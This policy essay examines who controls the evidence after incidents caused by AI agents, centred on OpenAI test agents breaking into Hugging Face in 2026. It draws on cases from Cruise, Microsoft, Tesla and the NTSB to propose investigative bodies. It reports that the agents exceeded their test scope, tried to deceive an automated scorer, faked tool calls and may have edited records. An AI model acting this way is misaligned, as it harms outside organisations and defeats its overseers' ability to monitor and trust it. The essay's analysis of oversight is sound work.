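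But the Act largely exempts research and testing on models that a company hasn't put on the market. OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model. GPT-5.6 Sol is on the market, so OpenAI's duty to report might depend on the roughly 5% of attacking agents that ran on it.

| Law | Would it cover the intrusion? | Deadline after discovery | Counting from 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Perhaps, as deception of the developer | 15 days | 4 August |
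| New York's RAISE Act, had it been in force | Perhaps, for the same reason | 72 hours | 23 July |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Arguably, as a cyberattack by GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 days | 25 July |

OpenAI publicly named its models on 21 July, before any of these deadlines, so a legal duty would have done little to speed up disclosure in this case. A European report should still have contained more about the cause.

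All three deadlines run from the moment the developer finds out. The intrusion ended on 13 July, and OpenAI's slow discovery did not count against it under these rules. Anthropic took seven months to find its January break-in, and the reporting period would have started only in August. A developer that monitors its models badly therefore gets more time to report. Regulators could reduce this problem by also requiring developers to search their records regularly, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

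### The subpoenas of October 2026

California could investigate the intrusion without first deciding whether it met SB 53's definition. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served the company with a subpoena at the start of October. In *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, Duball describes the subpoena as an attempt to compel more detail about the security of OpenAI's models and the risks they pose. Bonta said developers have a responsibility to ensure that their models don't carry out cyberattacks, including during testing, and that he wanted to determine whether OpenAI had failed to meet that responsibility.

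That question covers what METR had to leave out. Bonta's office can ask what OpenAI's managers knew in June, who decided to continue the tests, and whether the safeguards were adequate. It can also look beyond 13 July. By 30 September, OpenAI had sent notices to 100 outside organisations about activity by its misaligned models, so the Hugging Face intrusion was only one of the incidents an investigator might want to examine.

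The FTC, which enforces US consumer-protection law, followed on 14 October by sending OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that each demand is more than 50 pages long and that the FTC asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing material and privacy policies. Curi's unnamed source also said that the FTC planned to make senior executives testify and to send demands to third-party AI organisations later. If those organisations include evaluators, the FTC might ask METR for its notes as well as asking OpenAI for METR's fuller private report.

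The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices that harm consumers, a purpose that doesn't fit this kind of incident very well. Its lawyers will want to know whether OpenAI and Anthropic misled customers about safety, which explains the request for marketing material. METR started by asking why an agent believed a scorer would read its transcript. The FTC's lawyers have less reason to work that out, though they could need the answer if a company blamed an unforeseeable fault in its model.

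Subpoenas are also slow, and the public may see little of what they produce. A company can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the agency has to go to court if the company still refuses to comply. Federal law generally keeps the documents confidential during the investigation. By contrast, METR's 91-page report appeared within a month of its first visit. The FTC could collect far more than METR saw, but might publish none of it unless it brings a case.

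In October, after what it called Anthropic's "fraudulent" use of government systems, Trump's Super Intelligence Force announced that companies across the industry must immediately report and fix incidents. Curi calls this a mandate but doesn't identify a law behind it. The safety framework that the companies had agreed with the White House shortly before the announcement is non-binding.

### What lawyers can keep back

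A company can withhold some records even under a subpoena. In the United States, attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to get legal advice. The work-product doctrine protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit. Companies have used both to withhold reports written by the security firms that investigated their breaches.

A ruling against the bank Capital One shows a limit of the second protection. In 2019 a hacker obtained the bank's data on about 100 million people in the United States. Capital One already had a contract under which the security firm Mandiant would respond to incidents. After the breach, the bank's outside lawyers signed a new agreement under which Mandiant would do essentially the same work but report to them.

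Customers sued Capital One and asked for Mandiant's report. In May 2020, a federal magistrate judge in Virginia ordered the company to produce it. He found that the bank would have commissioned a very similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit, so the lawyers' involvement didn't make it protected work product. Capital One had also initially paid for the work with money set aside for business expenses, and had shared the report with about 50 employees, four regulators and an accounting firm. A district judge upheld the order the next month.

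The ruling helps people seeking forensic reports, but companies can also learn from it how to protect future reports. They can have lawyers commission a separate investigation, limit who sees the findings, and keep the investigation apart from the work of fixing the problem. They can also ask investigators to put less in writing. A developer that takes these steps may learn less from its own incident.

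The same rules would apply to an AI developer. OpenAI hired CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the intrusion. If OpenAI's lawyers commissioned that work because they expected lawsuits, the company could try to withhold CrowdStrike's written findings. It would have a much harder time withholding the agents' transcripts, because its systems recorded them in the ordinary course of business, and sending an existing record to a lawyer doesn't make it privileged.

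An opponent in a lawsuit could receive all 1,300 transcripts without any of the analysis needed to understand them. The logs might be enough in an ordinary breach, but METR needed six days, help from OpenAI's researchers and $400,000 of computing to understand these transcripts as well as it did. A small company suing OpenAI might therefore be unable to use evidence it had a legal right to obtain.

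A developer that shares privileged material with an invited outsider may lose the privilege. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise giving METR raw records but not the developer's own conclusions, or giving it nothing until the risk of litigation has passed. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, but the published accounts don't give the reason, and it may have had nothing to do with privilege.

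### What a lawsuit can bring out

Anyone who sues a developer in a US court can use discovery, the stage at which each side must give the other relevant evidence. The court can also order the developer to preserve records. In May 2025, a magistrate judge hearing the copyright cases that The New York Times and others had brought against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order lasted until late September. The court later required OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

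That order overrode OpenAI's 30-day retention limit and some users' own requests to delete their conversations, so it reduced the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the dispute. A victim also has to suspect the right developer before asking a court for help. The organisations that Anthropic's models broke into couldn't have sued Anthropic before it told them what had happened.

Discovery works only if the company finds and produces what it has. *Benavides v. Tesla*, which went to trial in Florida in 2025, shows how an opponent can catch a company that doesn't. In 2019, a Tesla running Autopilot driver-assistance software went through a junction in Key Largo and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

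Within minutes, the car had sent a package of crash data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Tesla later told the plaintiffs that it couldn't find the data. They obtained the car's Autopilot computer and hired an expert, who recovered enough from its memory to show that the car had uploaded the data. Tesla then found the data on its servers and said it had made mistakes but hadn't hidden anything deliberately. The plaintiffs used the data at trial to show what the car had detected before the crash. The jury held Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages.

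The plaintiffs succeeded because part of the evidence was in the wrecked car, outside Tesla's control. The victim of an AI agent rarely has anything as useful, since the model runs on the developer's machines. Hugging Face came closest, because its staff had recovered the agents' commands from the hijacked machine on Modal. If it sued OpenAI and the company produced transcripts without those commands, Hugging Face could show the court what was missing.

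## Whether control of the evidence gives control over what follows

A subpoena or a lawsuit can take months to bring out a developer's records, and politicians may settle on a response to an incident before then. If so, holding the evidence may be a source of power. The argument has four steps:

1. Decisions after an incident, such as fines, suspensions and new rules, depend on an account of what caused it.
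2. That account depends on records.
3. Whoever holds the records can choose how much to release, when, and to whom.
4. The holder therefore has leverage over the decisions.

Leverage here means that the holder of the evidence gets a more favorable decision than it would have if everyone had seen the same records. Nobody can observe this directly, because the alternative decision never happens. But past cases can provide evidence for or against each step.

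### Where the argument comes from

Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, argue that regulators need to know how large a risk is, what causes it and what each remedy would do, and that the companies they regulate are often the best source of this information. When Firestone tyres were failing, for example, US road-safety regulators had to work out how much heat, low pressure, tyre design and vehicle design each contributed. Companies willingly share facts that help them but have reason to withhold the rest.

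An industry's silence can break down, though, because one company could gain by talking even if all the companies may be better off when nobody does. Coglianese and colleagues accept that a regulator may have to give one company some influence in return for its information, and think the public can benefit from the exchange.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) apply a similar argument to AI in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. After Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the choices that led to it. Politicians were asking for firm evidence before they would regulate. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024 and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". If companies keep the evidence to themselves and legislators won't act without it, the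 companies have little need to argue against regulation. Casper and colleagues therefore want the first rules to make more evidence available.

Governments can also withhold evidence. Egloff points out in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia* that a government chooses whether to reveal an intrusion and how much evidence to show, and that political motives affect which cases the public hears about.

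The choice can be expensive for other people. The United States and its allies blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive computer worm that spread around the world in 2017. Insurers used cyberwar exclusions to reject claims from companies that had suffered hundreds of millions of dollars in damage (Eichensehr, 2020, *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*). They would have found this much harder if governments had blamed criminals.

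### What each holder would be expected to gain

If control of the evidence gives control over what follows, each holder should get the response that its own records make seem necessary. A developer's transcripts might point to a badly written prompt or an open network connection, which the developer can fix. A legislator who hears mainly that explanation may be content with self-regulation.

Intelligence agencies have the best evidence about foreign operators. A president who hears mostly about foreign operators may want more security controls, such as classified testing and export restrictions. AI institutes see what models do when their safety filters are off, so they can argue that the law should require testing before release instead of leaving it to developers' consent.

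Control of the evidence can shape what follows without any dishonesty, since people tend to explain an event with the evidence they have. Anthropic's first explanation of its own incidents implied that the main fix was better test environments. Its later experiments, which outsiders couldn't have run without its help, shifted attention to how it trained its models. The company published those results even though they made it look worse, so a holder of evidence doesn't always use that control selfishly.

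### Cruise left out the worst part of a crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors company. The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

By the next morning, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging. That day, Cruise staff met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The officials say the video they saw ended when the taxi first stopped, and that nobody told them it had moved again. The DMV learned about the later movement from another agency, which Bloomberg News identified as the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA. The DMV received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October.

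The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) gives two grounds for suspending Cruise's permits: the vehicles weren't safe, and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The dragging alone might therefore have led to the suspension. But the DMV also complained that Cruise's omission had made it harder to evaluate the vehicles' safety effectively and promptly, which supports the view that regulators depend on companies' records.

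Cruise later published a review by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm it had hired. The review found no proof that staff had meant to mislead regulators in the meetings. Staff had planned to play the full video without explaining it, but connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly. The firm still blamed Cruise for the suspension, calling it a "self-inflicted wound".

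Prosecutors criminally charged Cruise over a written report it had sent to NHTSA. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, the report left out the dragging, although Cruise gave NHTSA the full video the same day. In 2024, Cruise accepted responsibility for the charge and agreed to pay $500,000. Transport Topics reports a further fine of $112,500 from California's utilities commission.

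By the end of the day after the crash, a federal agency had the most damaging record. Cruise could control only how it described the crash, and its description was easy to disprove.

Whether a company saves money by hiding evidence of a failure depends partly on how likely someone else is to expose it. As a rough illustration, suppose that admitting the failure costs $10 million and getting caught hiding it costs $40 million. If the probability of exposure is *p*, hiding the failure costs an average of $40 million × *p*, which is less than the cost of admitting it only if *p* is below 25%.

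Cruise was almost certain to be exposed. Anthropic was much less likely to be, because the victims it had contacted hadn't noticed the break-ins, but it disclosed them anyway. The calculation leaves out conscience, legal duties and the trust a company can earn by admitting an incident. It also assumes that the chance of exposure is fixed, although a company's employees can raise it by talking.

Cruise kept some influence over the explanation of the crash. Exponent, an engineering firm it hired, found that the taxi had mistaken the collision for a side impact and so pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Cruise published a redacted version of this analysis, changed the software and filed a recall. Regulators could see from the video that the taxi had dragged someone, but explaining why required Cruise's data and software.

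### Microsoft charged extra for the evidence

In May and June 2023, hackers whom investigators linked to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people through Microsoft's cloud. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers had stolen a Microsoft signing key, which let them forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in.

The US State Department detected the 2023 intrusion into Microsoft Exchange Online before Microsoft did. It used an alert it had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", which analysed a log of access to its mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains that Microsoft provided this log only to customers who paid for a premium service. A department with a cheaper licence couldn't have set up the same alert.

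Long before the theft, Microsoft's decision to charge for the log had influenced which customers would have their own evidence. AI developers make a similar choice when they decide how much of an agent's reasoning and activity to show customers.

Even the State Department had only part of the evidence, since only Microsoft could identify most of the other victims. Microsoft also controlled the public explanation for several months. On 6 September 2023, it wrote that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file a computer saves when it fails. It soon realised that it had no evidence of a crash dump containing the key, and told the Board so in November. But it didn't correct the post until 12 March 2024, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans to.

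This delay didn't save Microsoft from criticism. The Board, a US government panel that included experts from private companies, called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. It reached these conclusions without knowing how the hackers had obtained the key. Microsoft didn't know either, even after developing 46 hypotheses to investigate. The Board could rely on simpler facts, such as Microsoft having learned of the theft from a customer. It also interviewed other cloud companies and found they had security controls that Microsoft lacked.

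Investigators could use the same method when an AI developer's records are incomplete or unavailable. If they couldn't establish why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they could still ask how other developers isolate their hacking tests, and whether those developers would have continued after an alert like the one in June.

Microsoft's customers gained access to more evidence after the incident. The Record reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had objected to companies having to pay extra for critical security logs. In July 2023, Microsoft agreed to make more of them available. By early 2024 it was extending them to all federal agencies that used its audit service, whatever their licence, and doubling the default retention period to 180 days. Officials didn't need the Board's findings to get this change, because the State Department's experience had already shown how useful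 the log was.

The Board fared worse than Microsoft. In January 2025, the new Trump administration removed its members while they were investigating Salt Typhoon, a series of intrusions into telephone companies. According to Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025), a former member expected that any replacements would have to start largely from scratch. Senators wrote to the government asking it to restore the Board (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025). The case gives AI institutes little reason to expect that good investigations will earn them a secure mandate.

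### Holders can lose control of the story

If the holder of the evidence waits too long, others may explain the incident first. On 14 June 2016, the US Democratic National Committee and CrowdStrike blamed Russian hackers for breaking into the committee's network. The next day, Russian military intelligence invented a hacker called "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to have done it. The US government didn't publicly blame Russia until 7 October. Egloff argues that the government's silence left room for the false story.

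Releasing evidence can also weaken a holder's case. When the FBI revealed that North Korean hackers had forgotten to hide their internet addresses during the Sony attack, doubters found other explanations for the addresses. Egloff concludes that a government can attribute an attack successfully without publishing specific evidence. In the Democratic Party and NotPetya cases, governments persuaded some audiences by building on private companies' findings and on their own agencies' reputation. Reputation would help an AI developer less if it were accused of causing the incident it is explaining.

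Private investigators make it harder for a government to control the account of an incident. Eichensehr writes in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution* that private attributions are often faster and more detailed than governments', and cover cases on which governments choose to stay silent. Her examples are state cyberattacks, which leave traces on many companies' systems. Fewer outsiders have evidence to examine when the main record is a model's transcript.

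OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation, but it couldn't control how people used the published findings. Common Dreams reported that the agents had hidden their behaviour from OpenAI's human workers, although METR had found that the agents' main target was the automated scorer. Arnold and Llerena described the scorer more accurately and used the finding to argue for a federal investigative agency.

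### Who gained powers after the summer of 2026

The table compares the evidence that each party held about the summer's incidents with what it had gained or begun by late autumn.

| Party | Evidence about the incidents | What it gained or began |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Transcripts, training records and the models themselves | A voluntary accord under which the industry largely polices itself, but also government investigations |
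| Hugging Face | Its own server logs and the agents' recovered commands | Early talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator |
| METR | Records that OpenAI chose to share | Access similar to an employee's at Anthropic |
| AISI | Full records of its own incident, and tests of the models | Its access to closed models still depends on developers' consent |
| US intelligence agencies | None publicly known | Their director leads the new AI task force |
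| California's attorney general and the FTC | None of their own when they began | Investigations under existing powers |
| European Commission | None publicly known | Power to enforce the AI Act, on a date set before the incidents |

The developers had the most evidence, and the accord is roughly what one would expect if that gave them control over what followed. But their evidence can't explain where the voluntary approach came from, because the US government already favoured it before the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) describes an executive order from early June that invited developers to give the government access to models 30 days before release and explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. In mid-July, before OpenAI named its models, the White House was reviewing a plan for a self-regulatory body like FINRA, which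 oversees American stockbrokers. Control of the evidence may have helped the industry keep this approach after the intrusion.

Companies also have other ways to influence policy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines the evidence cited in public comments on US AI regulation. Businesses cited less evidence of every type than other commenters, and relied mostly on websites. The paper describes the industry as having an enormous advantage in lobbying, the media and congressional testimony. This makes lobbying a plausible rival explanation for the industry's success, but it doesn't refute the leverage argument, because companies could have cited little while holding back their best evidence.

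The intelligence agencies fit the argument less well. Their director gained a new role, although no agency is known to have helped attribute the main incidents. Alarm about what models could do may have mattered more than control of the evidence. Connor Leahy of Control AI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, told Fortune that the heads of the CIA and the National Security Agency had expressed grave concerns after Anthropic introduced Mythos. That was months before the Hugging Face intrusion.

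California and the FTC already had legal authority and used it to demand evidence, which is the reverse of the order in the argument. The European Commission's new powers came on a timetable unrelated to the incidents.

So far, legal authority and political standing explain who gained what in these cases better than possession of the records does. There are too few cases to establish causation, and some of the investigations may still lead to new rules.

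### Governments can act without forensic proof

How much proof a government needs depends on what it wants to do. Eichensehr explains in *Cyberattack Attribution as Empowerment and Constraint* that international law lets a state answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be illegal, but only against the state responsible. If it takes them against the wrong state, it breaks the law itself. It can expel diplomats or impose economic sanctions without attributing the act to anyone, provided that doing so breaks none of its legal obligations.

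Domestic decisions also differ in how much proof they require. A prosecutor has to prove that a company broke the law, whereas a government department may have much more freedom to stop using a supplier it distrusts.

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about how the military could use Claude. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026), Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. On 25 September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one.

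The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026), in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. That argument was about what the company might do, which forensic records of past events could not settle. Anthropic claimed that it had no control over models the Pentagon had deployed, but the majority still upheld the designation.

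In August, a federal court in California found that the government's parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The case depended more on the government's motives than on anything the models had done.

The government had also moved quickly against Anthropic in June, imposing export controls on Fable and Mythos after Amazon found a way round Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models for everyone, including its own employees. It presumably knew more about its safeguards than Amazon did, but this didn't prevent the restrictions.

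The government lifted its restrictions two weeks later. By then, Anthropic had strengthened the safeguards and agreed to help build a shared framework for grading "jailbreaks", which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't stop the government from acting, but the framework gave it a say in how jailbreaks would be measured.

Politicians can also make demands before they have a full explanation. Within about a day of OpenAI's announcement, Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety tests and incident disclosure, though nobody outside OpenAI had yet examined the transcripts. But working out the details of a mandatory test is much harder without the developer's records, because it requires knowing what went wrong.

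### When evidence brings leverage

Whoever holds the evidence has the most leverage when officials need to know why a model acted and nobody else has a record that would expose a misleading answer, especially if officials must decide before they can compel disclosure.

The Hugging Face intrusion met these conditions only in part. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so OpenAI could not have kept it secret, and the clues that both companies had found would have made a denial risky. A victim can use its records to force a developer to admit what its model did, but those records rarely show why the model did it. Outsiders learned why the agents broke in only because OpenAI let METR read the transcripts.

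Some victims have no useful records, or never look at the ones they have. Anthropic therefore had much more influence over the account of its incidents than OpenAI had over the account of its own, although Anthropic did not use all of that influence.

Records also give their holder less leverage when they show that the holder was at fault. OpenAI's June alert could count against the company in California's investigation, much as Tesla's crash data did at trial. Anthropic's training records documented a decision about Mythos 5 that the company now calls a mistake. Such records are a liability for their holder, provided that someone else knows they exist and can obtain them.

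A developer that expects this might decide to keep fewer records. That would deprive investigators of evidence, but it would also leave the developer unable to support an innocent explanation. Microsoft had no logs showing how the hackers took its key, and their absence did not reassure the Board.

On this evidence, the leverage argument is too strong as a claim about whether governments will act. It is more convincing as a claim about the technical content of their rules. This is because officials can order a company to make its tests safer without knowing how, but somebody then has to define "safer".

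The California and FTC investigations will probably have more effect on how managers respond to warnings, and on what companies tell customers, than on the technical details of testing. Developers will probably have the most influence over those details, such as how to isolate a hacking test or grade a jailbreak. If a serious attack involves stolen weights or a foreign operator, intelligence agencies will likely gain influence, because they may have the only evidence of who was behind it.

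The forecast about developers would look wrong if investigators used their legal powers to publish a detailed account of the Hugging Face intrusion, and legislators then used that account to write strict testing rules over the developers' objections.

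## How the evidence could be shared

After a plane crash in the United States, a government board takes the flight recorders, and the manufacturer has to cooperate. No government body has that role for AI incidents. The four main options are an independent investigator with subpoena power; a joint investigation by the developer, the victim and the government; tiered disclosure, in which a few cleared people see the raw records and the public sees the findings; and an international body. Governments could combine several of these.

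### How air crash investigators get their evidence

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has five members, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms. It can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine a company or ground an aircraft. It makes recommendations, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, decides whether to follow them. The NTSB began inside the Department of Transportation, and Congress separated the two in the 1970s because the board often has to judge the department's own work.

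The board has only about 400 employees, so it can't keep an expert on every engine and control system. It borrows experts from the companies involved, under what it calls the party system:

1. The lead investigator invites organisations that had some part in the accident and can supply technical staff. These usually include the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union. Only the FAA has a right to take part.
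2. The parties' experts join working groups under NTSB staff, each covering a subject such as engines or maintenance, and see the evidence their group collects. Parties can't send lawyers, or anyone who represents claimants or insurers.
3. The groups write factual reports, and each party may submit its own view of the cause.
4. NTSB staff analyse the evidence without the parties, and the five members vote on the probable cause.

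Parties also agree not to publish anything about the investigation without the board's permission. In June 2024, a Boeing executive gave reporters details of the investigation into why a door plug (a panel covering an unused exit) blew off one of the company's aircraft. The NTSB cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation but could still subpoena the company. In 2018, the NTSB removed Tesla as a party after the company released details of a fatal crash involving its Autopilot software, though Tesla said it had decided to leave.

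An airline must report an accident immediately and preserve the wreckage, flight recorders and related records until the NTSB takes custody. When an American Airlines jet ran off a runway in Wyoming in December 2010, the airline flew the recorders to its base in Tulsa and downloaded some of their data before handing them to the NTSB. The NTSB found no sign that this had damaged the data but still removed the airline from the investigation.

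These rules don't help if the recording no longer exists. The cockpit recorder on the aircraft with the faulty door plug kept only the latest two hours of sound. Nobody cut its power in time, so it recorded over the accident. An AI developer that deletes prompts after 30 days creates the same problem, though investigators have longer to act.

The NTSB also investigates accidents involving aircraft that are not yet on sale. The Flight Test Safety Committee's talk *Working With The NTSB* covers what organisations that test new aircraft should expect if one crashes. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 crashed during a test flight in New Mexico, killing all four people on board. The NTSB blamed Gulfstream for using take-off speeds that were too low and for failing to properly investigate the aircraft's unexpected rolls on earlier flights. OpenAI's agreement with METR excluded the company's safeguards,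 which ruled out this kind of finding about the warnings in June.

The party system would suit AI incidents fairly well. METR needed OpenAI's researchers to explain how the datasets fitted together, and a government investigator would need their help too. Hugging Face could send engineers even if it planned to sue OpenAI, as long as it sent no lawyers. But an investigator that depends on companies' experts may adopt their assumptions. In a review of the NTSB's work around 2000, the think tank RAND warned about the parties' conflicts of interest and urged the board to use more independent experts.

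Taking custody of the evidence would be harder than in aviation. Crash investigators can carry a flight recorder to a laboratory, but an AI agent's records are files on many servers, and usually only the developer knows where to look. Investigators of an AI incident would need the right to run their own searches. Tamper-evident logs would help them check that no records had been changed before they arrived.

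### Proposals for an AI investigator

In a September 2026 article in The Guardian, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI proposed a body modelled on the US National Transportation Safety Board. The body could compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved, and work with outside experts such as METR. Common Dreams quotes the article at length.

Arnold and Llerena include several limits to protect developers. An investigation would open only after clear triggers and would have to stick to the incident. The law would protect some confidential information, and one agency could have priority so that companies didn't face duplicate inquiries. The limit on scope needs careful drafting, because if "the incident" meant only the break-in at Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, the investigator couldn't ask why OpenAI had continued its tests in June. Congress could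 avoid this by letting the investigator trace the causes as far back as they go.

Later that month, Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill to create a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. Johnson (2026), in *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks*, reports that the board would have five members serving five-year terms, with no more than three from one party. It could subpoena witnesses and would have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts, but it would not assign legal fault. It would also study narrowly averted hacks by AI agents.

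The bill covers hacks that affect federal information systems or critical infrastructure. Hugging Face isn't a federal agency, but it might count as critical infrastructure because the US government includes information technology among the critical infrastructure sectors. OpenAI's lawyers could dispute whether a platform for sharing models belongs in that sector. A 2023 proposal from the US Department of Homeland Security would have avoided this dispute because it also covered incidents affecting "non-Federal information systems" (DHS, 2023). The proposal would have given the Cyber Safety Review Board, which criticised Microsoft in 2024, a permanent basis in law. Congress didn't pass it, so the Trump administration could remove the board's members without changing a law.

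Other bills would supply parts of the system. The AI Kill Switch Act, covered in Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), would require developers to be able to shut a model down immediately and to preserve forensic records, without which a subpoena may produce nothing. U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would improve the tracking of AI incidents. DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026) reported another proposal for a board in November, this time with support from both parties.

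The chances of passing any of these are hard to judge. Johnson (2026) wrote in December, in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, that House Democrats planned to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. A new board would probably start small. Herr (2024), who leads a cybersecurity programme at the Atlantic Council, told senators that the first American body for investigating air accidents dates from the 1920s. The NTSB's present powers took decades to develop.

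### The Hugging Face intrusion with an investigator in place

Suppose that by June 2026 the United States had an AI investigator with the NTSB's powers, and that developers and victims had to report break-ins by AI agents immediately and preserve the evidence. Suppose also that Hugging Face reported its intrusion on 14 July, the day after it ended. The table shows what happened and what would probably have been different.

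| Date | What happened | With an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | OpenAI found that an intruder had taken control of its package store, Artifactory, and rebuilt it | If near misses counted, OpenAI would report this and copy the server before rebuilding it |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests | Probably no change, since the investigator could only recommend a halt |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Probably no change |
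| 14–15 July | Hugging Face was investigating alone | The investigator sends its clues to every frontier developer and tells them to search and preserve their records |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion; OpenAI asked about it as a customer | OpenAI's search finds transcripts that mention the attack |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI stopped the tests and the companies matched their evidence | The tests have already stopped, and investigators are at OpenAI |
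| 21 July | OpenAI named its models | The investigator has already named them and says who is taking part in the inquiry |
| 29 July–16 August | METR made three visits on OpenAI's terms | Investigators search records from May onwards and interview managers |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR published reports | The investigator has published a short preliminary report, with facts but no cause |
| 2027 or 2028 | No date set for any finding on responsibility | The investigator publishes its finding on the cause |

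The faster match is the least certain part of this, because it depends on OpenAI searching properly within two days. A single transcript that mentioned the attack would have been enough to make the match, though. Finding one on 16 July would have saved three or four days, during which other agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research systems.

An earlier copy of the agents' message board would also have been more reliable, because the agents would have had less chance to edit it first.

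Later, the investigator could have required OpenAI to make its internal-only research model available on an isolated machine. Researchers could then have rerun the attack with different instructions, which METR couldn't do. They could also have asked who knew what in June. Employees would have been answering under a legal order, so someone like Tomek Korbak wouldn't have had to guess how much OpenAI would let him tell an outsider.

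The public would also have had an official source of basic facts. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions on 23 July because the company was still investigating. Neither company had yet given the exact date of the attack. The NTSB usually gives such facts at briefings within days of a crash.

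But people might have known less about the agents' reasoning by the end of August. METR published excerpts from the agents' chains of thought, whereas the NTSB's preliminary reports are usually short. The NTSB often needs one to two years to decide on a cause. UPS Flight 2976, a cargo plane, crashed in Kentucky in November 2025, and the NTSB held its hearing six months later. An AI investigator would also have as many transcripts to go through as METR did. It could keep the public better informed by letting METR publish its own analysis, as long as METR didn't announce a cause on the investigator's behalf.

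### Joint investigation on terms agreed beforehand

Companies and governments could start a joint investigation without waiting for Congress. The developer, the victim and a government body would each bring their own records, and they would agree by contract, before any incident, who could see which records. METR and OpenAI, by contrast, negotiated their arrangement after the intrusion, when OpenAI already knew what it had to lose.

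Xiyue (2026), in *The First 72 Hours After a Frontier-AI Incident*, suggests a timetable for this, which the essay presents as an early proposal for others to criticise:

- In the first six hours, the developer secures its logs, records the model's version and keeps observations separate from explanations.
- By 24 hours, an independent evaluator has secure access to the evidence and can challenge the developer's preliminary report.
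- By 48 hours, experts advise on what happened and how far it might spread, and officials decide whether to suspend the model or warn others.
- By 72 hours, the public learns whether the model is still running, who is investigating and when to expect more.

Xiyue wants each report to give confidence levels, competing explanations and any disagreement among the investigators. These details would have been useful in July, when Anthropic explained its own incidents with more confidence than its later experiments supported.

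The timetable gives outsiders too little time to check the evidence. METR didn't learn that agents had faked tool calls until its third visit, more than two weeks after it started. The timetable also starts only when somebody notices the incident, so it wouldn't have helped with the January break-in that Anthropic found in August. For the first six hours, only the developer has the evidence. Automatically depositing hashes with an outsider would make that less worrying.

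Even so, agreeing on contacts in advance could prevent basic failures. In June, OpenAI's agents broke into a statistics portal used by Services Australia, the government's social services agency. OpenAI learned of this in August. According to Johnson, Australia's prime minister said the company notified him only on 10 September, when it sent its findings to a general government inbox. The delay was between 10 and 40 days, depending on when in August OpenAI found out. A contract could have named an official for OpenAI to call the same day.

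Publication is the most difficult term. If every party has to approve the report, the developer can block it or weaken it. If the government can publish alone, developers may be reluctant to sign. One compromise is to give the parties, say, 30 days to agree on a factual report, after which each may publish its own version with trade secrets removed. The victim would still have its own logs and could use them to challenge a misleading account.

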